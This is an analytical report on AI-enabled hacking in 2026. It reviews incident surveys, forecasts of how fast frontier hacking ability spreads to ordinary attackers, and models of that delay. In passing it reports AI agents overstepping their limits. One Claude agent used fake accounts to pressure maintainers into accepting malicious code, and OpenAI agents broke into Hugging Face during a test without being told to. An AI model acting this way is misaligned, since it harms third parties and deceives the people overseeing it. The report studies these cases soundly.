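| ARTEX break-ins | Carried out much of the attack | The FBI and Check Point |
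| CyberStrikeAI campaign against Japanese targets | Automated hacking for the attackers | TrendAI |
| Claude looking up public vote counts in Georgia | Acted without a request, with no attacker involved | Anthropic |

The last row shows how broad the label became. Lake also includes a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into somebody else's open-source project. The agent used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept the code, but they refused. Such cases matter for AI safety, but they aren't evidence of what criminals do.

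Other October events can be explained without AI. Lake attributes some to human error, and Silcock's list includes Linux vulnerabilities that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. An intruder also tried to break into a server belonging to Alpine Linux, a version of the operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) explains that the administrators had upgraded one program on the server but not the Ruby software underneath it, which contained the flaw.

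### How much attacks increased

Counting all break-ins avoids having to decide which ones involved AI. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms, most of which reported a sharp rise in break-ins in October. Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates break-ins, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

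| Firm | Change in incidents or attacks, October 2026 against October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
| Kroll | +72% |
| LevelBlue | +60% |
| Rapid7 | +41% |
| Booz Allen | +27% |
| Sophos | No change |
| Huntress | No change |

The median increase is 41%. Three more firms reported increases of about two-thirds, though they did not all measure from the same month, and including them raises the median to about 63%. Both figures are large increases for one year, but far smaller than the tripling reported in headlines.

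These firms sell help after a break-in, and they didn't all count the same thing. In a frightening month, customers also call about things they would otherwise ignore. Rapid7 described a rise over the whole year rather than a sudden jump in October, and its count of severe incidents stayed level. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president there, was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

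The survey is good evidence that attacks increased, but the link to AI is an inference from timing and the responders' opinions. Claims Journal's article doesn't report how many of the incidents involved AI. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. The article mentions this theft alongside breaches that people attribute to AI tools, but gives no evidence that AI was involved.

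### Lambert's argument about open weights

A few weeks before the worst of October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the fear of them was exaggerated. He judged that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, and he saw little sign that much had changed in the month or more since its parameters became public. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have increased and accelerated attacks, but not caused a new kind of disaster.

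In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) reports steady criticism. Some critics objected that people worried about AI had never predicted a true disaster. He answered by quoting the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

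He still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. But he pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that people who run large digital products had faced most of the trouble so far.

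Lambert was right to ask for visible harm, since forecasts of catastrophe should be testable, but a month was too short a test. Attackers need time to build or find a harness, and victims need time to notice a break-in and report it. For example, the FBI published its ARTEX warning about three months after the attacks it describes began.

The release of GLM-5.3 is also a poor stand-in for a leak of Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3's parameters came out, Anthropic's partners had had months to use Mythos to look for flaws, a head start that a leak in April would have removed. Little harm in September could mean that the model was never very dangerous, or that the delay prevented more.

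The later evidence fits Lambert's "acceleration" fairly well. A 41% or 63% rise in incidents is serious, and it exhausted responders, but most companies kept running. In September CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) had quoted experts who thought familiar security controls could largely contain the threat. Those controls still depend on people installing patches in time. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up the defence.

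## Forecasts of 12 to 24 months set against the record

The forecast that frontier AI hacking will reach ordinary attackers in 12 to 24 months seems to be a summary of several forecasts published between January 2025 and July 2026, rather than one person's prediction. Those forecasts were about different attackers and capabilities, so some have already failed while others aren't due yet.

### Where the numbers came from

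The closest thing to an original source for the 24-month forecast is a January 2025 warning from Goldilock, a British security startup, that the world had about two years to prepare for AI-powered cyber weapons. Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025) reports that Goldilock meant malware that would worm through networks as Stuxnet did but could also adapt to each system to avoid detection. Goldilock was forecasting a new kind of weapon and didn't say how soon ordinary criminals would have it.

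In Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (October 2025), Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, was sure that state hackers would build tools to automate everything from spotting flaws to launching attacks. He was unsure only whether it would take three, six or 12 months.

Heather Adkins, a vice-president of security engineering at Google, addressed the question of ordinary attackers more directly on the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025). The hosts planned to ask whether autonomous attack tools would reach the average attacker within 6 to 12 months. ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec* quotes part of her answer. She most feared a model that could break into any company on request within a week. "If that ends up happening," she expected "a slow ramp over the six to 18 months." The range was conditional,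 and it isn't clear whether she was counting from the podcast or from the day such a model appeared. She thought a complete attack kit was probably a few years away. Two months earlier, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, she and her co-authors had called their predictions "all speculations".

The best-known 12-month forecast is the press's interpretation of the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). In June 2026 Quartz reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Fable 5 to reach the general public "within twelve months". CyberScoop had written "within the year". Neither phrase appears in the statement. The agencies wrote that frontier models would transform attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They named no models and gave no date for public availability. The Next Web's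 *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* noted the missing deadline, but it also attributed to the agencies a warning that dangerous models were "months away" from public release.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more careful forecast in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It thought AI tools were highly likely (80–90%) to give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely (25–35%) "to 2027", which could mean the start or end of that year. The percentages come from the British government's standard scale, which the report uses.

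IAPS gave the most precise dates. In spring 2026, it used an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones to conclude that adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos by November "or sooner". It also expected that by the end of the decade, agents would be able to run a whole operation almost unaided. In an illustrative timeline from researchers, such agents might reach more states and criminal groups one to three years after they first appear, and individuals after three to seven. Those periods haven't begun, because the agents don't exist yet.

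In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown estimated that organisations had six months before AI finished reshaping cybercrime (Sivesind 2026, *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*). The same month, Schneier thought that having AI companies monitor users and report malicious requests would gain "a few months at best", because open models will not do this.

| Forecaster | Date | Starting point | End point | Range |
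|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilock | January 2025 | The forecast | Malware that spreads and adapts by itself | About 2 years |
| NCSC | May 2025 | The forecast | More groups have AI hacking tools (highly likely) | To 2027 |
| NCSC | May 2025 | The forecast | Fully automated advanced attacks (unlikely) | To 2027 |
| Venables | October 2025 | The forecast | State hackers automate whole attacks | 3, 6 or 12 months |
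| Adkins | December 2025 | Unclear | Criminals can have a model break into any company | 6 to 18 months, if it happens |
| IAPS | Spring 2026 | Release of each closed model | Adversaries have its equal | About 7 months |
| Five Eyes | June 2026 | The forecast | Frontier models transform attack and defence | "Months" |
| Press version of Five Eyes | June 2026 | The forecast | The public has hacking ability like Fable 5's | 12 months |
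| ThreatDown | July 2026 | The forecast | AI has reshaped cybercrime | 6 months |
| Schneier | July 2026 | Monitoring by AI companies | Attackers use unmonitored models instead | "A few months at best" |

Averaging these forecasts would make no sense because they are about different things. Venables predicted what governments would build, IAPS what adversaries would possess, and ThreatDown the state of an entire criminal economy. Booz Allen isn't in the table because it gave no timeframe, writing only that other models were closing the gap with the leader "quickly".

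### Three parts of the total time

The time between a closed model's release and attacks by ordinary criminals with an equally capable model has three parts. The first, the capability lag, ends when someone releases an open-weight model that performs as well. The second, packaging, ends when a competent non-specialist can get that performance out of the model, which takes a harness, instructions and affordable hardware. The third, uptake, ends when attackers use the result on real victims.

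The measured lags of four to seven months cover only the first part, and the other two are easy to forget. Quartz, for example, concluded from a release lag of about half a year that restricted capabilities soon "circulate freely".

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains why the release lag can differ from what it calls substitution time, the time until a given group can use an adequate replacement for a restricted model. Attackers might steal the model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release, and they need only the fastest of these routes. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding per year and the routes are independent, the chances add up:

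λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …, with an average wait of 1/λ years

If an attacker has three routes that would each take three years on average, each has a rate of 1/3 per year. The rates add up to 1 per year, so the average wait for the fastest route is one year. An attacker can so get a substitute long before an open-weight release, or may not need one at all. IAPS describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to automate much of a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. He broke into hundreds of servers in under two months, before any of the open-weight models discussed here had caught up with Mythos Preview.

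A small criminal group may also have to wait longer than the release lag, because after downloading a model it still has to find the hardware to run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters on 27 July 2026, eleven days after offering the model as a service, but recommended running it on at least 64 AI processors.

The paper's model assumes that sophisticated attackers need an average of 1.05 years (about 13 months) to get a substitute and ordinary defenders need 1.43 years (about 17 months). These figures don't support the forecast of 12 to 24 months, even though both fall within it, because the paper presents them as illustrative inputs and lists both among six quantities that nobody has measured.

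### Mythos Preview, counted from April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The date when an open-weight model first reaches its level depends on which ability counts, since Epoch AI points out that discovering a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it are different skills.

Kimi K3 arrived first, 111 days later, but was not at the same level. UK AISI / CAISI had already found it well behind the best closed models, especially at completing exploits.

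GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate. Z.ai introduced it on 14 August but held back the parameters. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than the company had planned, and that Z.ai wanted to harden it first. The parameters went online on 28 August, 143 days (about 4.7 months) after the Mythos announcement.

GLM-5.3 scored a few points below Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and Epoch's combined index, so whether it matched Mythos Preview depends on how much a gap that small matters. Lambert treats GLM-5.3 as having crossed the threshold. Barry's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from October, puts it at about the level of the best closed models just before Mythos Preview.

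The target had also improved by then. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in six attempts out of ten in May, up from three in April. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. The calculation below uses the April version because measuring a lag requires a fixed target.

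| Part | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | 4.7 months | 10 months | The low value is measured, if GLM-5.3 counts as equal. The high value is assumed. |
| Packaging | 0 months | 6 months | Both assumed |
| Uptake | 1 month | 12 months | Both assumed |
| Total | 5.7 months | 28 months | |

The high value for the capability lag, ten months, applies if you think GLM-5.3 fell short. No open-weight model had clearly passed the stricter test by early December, so the lag on that test is already at least eight months. Ten months is the top of the range AISI measured in 2025.

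Packaging could take no time if attackers can connect a new model to a harness they already use. HexStrike-AI, one such harness, had been free for a year when GLM-5.3 came out. But Epoch's researchers spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox results and published them two months after the parameters appeared. GLM-5.3 also needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen. Six months would give people with less money and skill three times as long as Epoch took.

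The low value for uptake is a little longer than the time criminals took to start using EternalBlue, which was at most 18 days. The high value is half the two years between Sliver's release and its first documented misuse, on the assumption that attackers who already use AI tools will adopt a better model faster than a new kind of tool. If uptake took four years, as with Cobalt Strike, the total would be 64 months.

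Counted from 7 April 2026, the totals range from late September 2026 to August 2028, which includes the whole 12-to-24-month forecast. Packaging and uptake account for about three-quarters of the range's width, so better evidence on them would narrow it much more than settling whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If the two models are equal, a total of 12 to 24 months implies that packaging and uptake together take between 7.3 and 19.3 months.

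The sum is also less precise than it looks. Adding three low values or three high ones gives an extreme total, because the three parts are unlikely to all be low or all be high. The parts can overlap, because people build harnesses before the next model arrives. Some attackers can skip the first part by renting or stealing access, like the group that got into Mythos through a vendor. The public also learns of attacks late, as it did with ARTEX, so even if criminals had started using a Mythos-level model in late September, the first good report might not have appeared yet.

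### How much time defenders got

Defenders benefit from a delay only if they finish protecting their systems before it ends. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance of this:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders with early access finish deploying protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At the paper's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders take an average of 4.8 months to finish. With a head start of 143 days (τ = 0.39), they have about a 54% chance of finishing in time. For an organisation that takes a year on average (μ = 1), the chance falls to 27%.

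These percentages depend on invented rates, but the difference between the two kinds of organisation is realistic. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. A year's head start can be almost useless if defenders are slow and attackers are fast. In one of the paper's examples, where defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, the chance is 11%.

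Restrictions can slow defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in it suffered in July 2026, commercial AI services refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. One incident can't show how often this happens.

### Which forecasts held up

| Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldilock, self-spreading malware | January 2027 | Not yet decidable, probably too fast |
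| NCSC, wider access | 2027 | Correct |
| NCSC, full automation unlikely | 2027 | Too slow |
| Venables, automated state attacks | October 2026 | About right |
| Adkins, 6 to 18 months | Unclear | Not yet decidable |
| Adkins, complete kit in a few years | About 2028 | Probably too slow |
| IAPS, Opus 4.6 level | September 2026 | Too slow by two or three months |
| IAPS, Mythos level | November 2026 | Slightly too slow, or slightly too fast on the strict test |
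| Five Eyes, "months" | None | Too vague to score |
| Press version of Five Eyes | June 2027 | Not yet decidable |
| ThreatDown, six months | January 2027 | Not yet decidable |
| Schneier, "a few months" | None | About right |
| 12 to 24 months from Mythos Preview | April 2027 to April 2028 | Not yet decidable |

The NCSC's second forecast is the clearest miss. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had told them to attack the company. They ran mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then reported that two closed models, with their safeguards off, had taken over a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run. The NCSC had given this outcome roughly a 30% chance, so the outcome alone doesn't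 make the forecast unreasonable. But the agency had also written that skilled people would need to stay involved, and some ARTEX operators now set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it unaided.

Whether Adkins's forecast was too slow depends on what counts as a complete kit. Within eight months of her podcast, attackers were using ARTEX, which automates much of a break-in. But ARTEX can't break into whatever company a user chooses, so her conditional forecast is still unresolved.

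Venables's forecast held up well. It had less room for error because it was about what governments would do with the best tools available. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026, ten months after his remark.

The press version of the Five Eyes forecast has half come true. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had matched Fable 5 at finding flaws within 67 days of the statement, but it still trailed at exploiting them. Schneier's "few months" fits the 143 days, but he also wrote that small open models, especially in groups, are already "just as good as" the leading closed ones, which the government tests contradict.

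It may never be clear whether ThreatDown's forecast was right. In May, two months before ThreatDown started counting, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Other researchers saw no major change on criminal forums up to July. Both can be right, and someone could cite the first as proof that AI has reshaped cybercrime, or the second as proof that it hasn't.

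Forecasts of what models would be able to do mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of what attackers would do with them are vaguer, and a few were too dramatic. In April the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that if attackers got hold of Mythos, they would have exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth" and the result would be "chaos". He didn't predict a date, but the trouble so far has been much narrower. Thirteen verdicts, several of them on the same forecaster, are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this one from the three-part split. Tests can track models from month to month, whereas evidence on attackers arrives late and incomplete.

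### What the older techniques would have predicted

A forecaster in April 2026 could have relied on history instead of these opinions. The table adds each older lag to the release date of Mythos Preview, except in the first row. That row counts from the date GLM-5.3's parameters became available, because a leaked exploit, like those parameters, is a file that anyone can copy.

| Precedent | Its lag | Date it implies |
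|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, from leak to criminal use | 10 to 18 days | 7–15 September 2026 |
| Penetration-testing frameworks, from first product to free tool | 2 years | 2028 |
| Fuzzing, from the first coverage-guided fuzzers to AFL | 6 years | 2032 |
| Automated exploit generation, from first demonstration | At least 18 years | 2044 or later |
| Symbolic execution, from first demonstration | At least 21 years | 2047 or later |
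| Fuzzing, from the class project to AFL | 24 years | 2050 |

These dates are too far apart to be a useful forecast. The last three already look wrong, because GLM-5.3 could write browser exploits for a well-funded team within two months of its release, and nobody expects that to take another 18 years to become easy.

The starting date is also debatable. IAPS dates the first discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability by an AI model to 2024. That discovery meets the standard for a first demonstration, and by the same standard Mythos Preview was only an improvement. A free model that can write browser exploits appeared about two years after the 2024 discovery, which is as long as frameworks took to go from a commercial product to a free one. The same model appeared less than five months after Mythos Preview.

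Forecasters would have learned more from the historical record by looking at the causes instead of the averages. The techniques that stayed with specialists required expert knowledge from every user, and using a language model requires much less. That difference would have pointed forecasters to the top two rows, and so to a date between September 2026 and 2028, which is close to the range from the Mythos calculation. But the right rows are easier to pick in hindsight, and four techniques give little support for any rule.

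### Whether AI is one more case

The best argument for treating AI as one more case is that criminals still want money for little effort, and most already have easier ways to get it than writing a browser exploit. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google, told ThreatCluster's source that he worries less about elite state hackers than about a "Metasploit moment", when packaged tools give everyone else the ability. ARTEX, a testing tool that attackers took over, fits this precedent well.

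The strongest counterargument is that AI may have to be packaged into an easy-to-use tool only once. AFL made fuzzing easier but didn't make symbolic execution any easier, and Metasploit's developers had to add each new exploit to the framework. An AI harness can work with next year's model as well as this year's. If attackers already use one, downloading a new model gives them an improvement that would once have taken years of engineering.

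AI models also keep changing during the lag that forecasters are trying to measure. A fuzzer found much the same kinds of bugs a year after its release, but in AISI's latest test GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on a network that GPT-6 Astra took over every time. By the time Mythos-level hacking reaches ordinary attackers, the best closed models may have new abilities that take a different amount of time to spread. An accurate forecast for Mythos Preview would therefore give defenders only a little information about its successors.

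These arguments apply to different parts of the total time. The older techniques are probably a fair guide to uptake, because attackers' motives and habits have changed little. But the older techniques are a poor guide to the capability lag and packaging. The recent measurements of AI models are much better evidence for those two parts, even though they cover less than two years.

AI could also spread more slowly than the older techniques, because its spread depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. If those companies withheld their strongest models, the capability lag could grow from months to years, and the short lags measured in 2026 would no longer be a guide to later ones.
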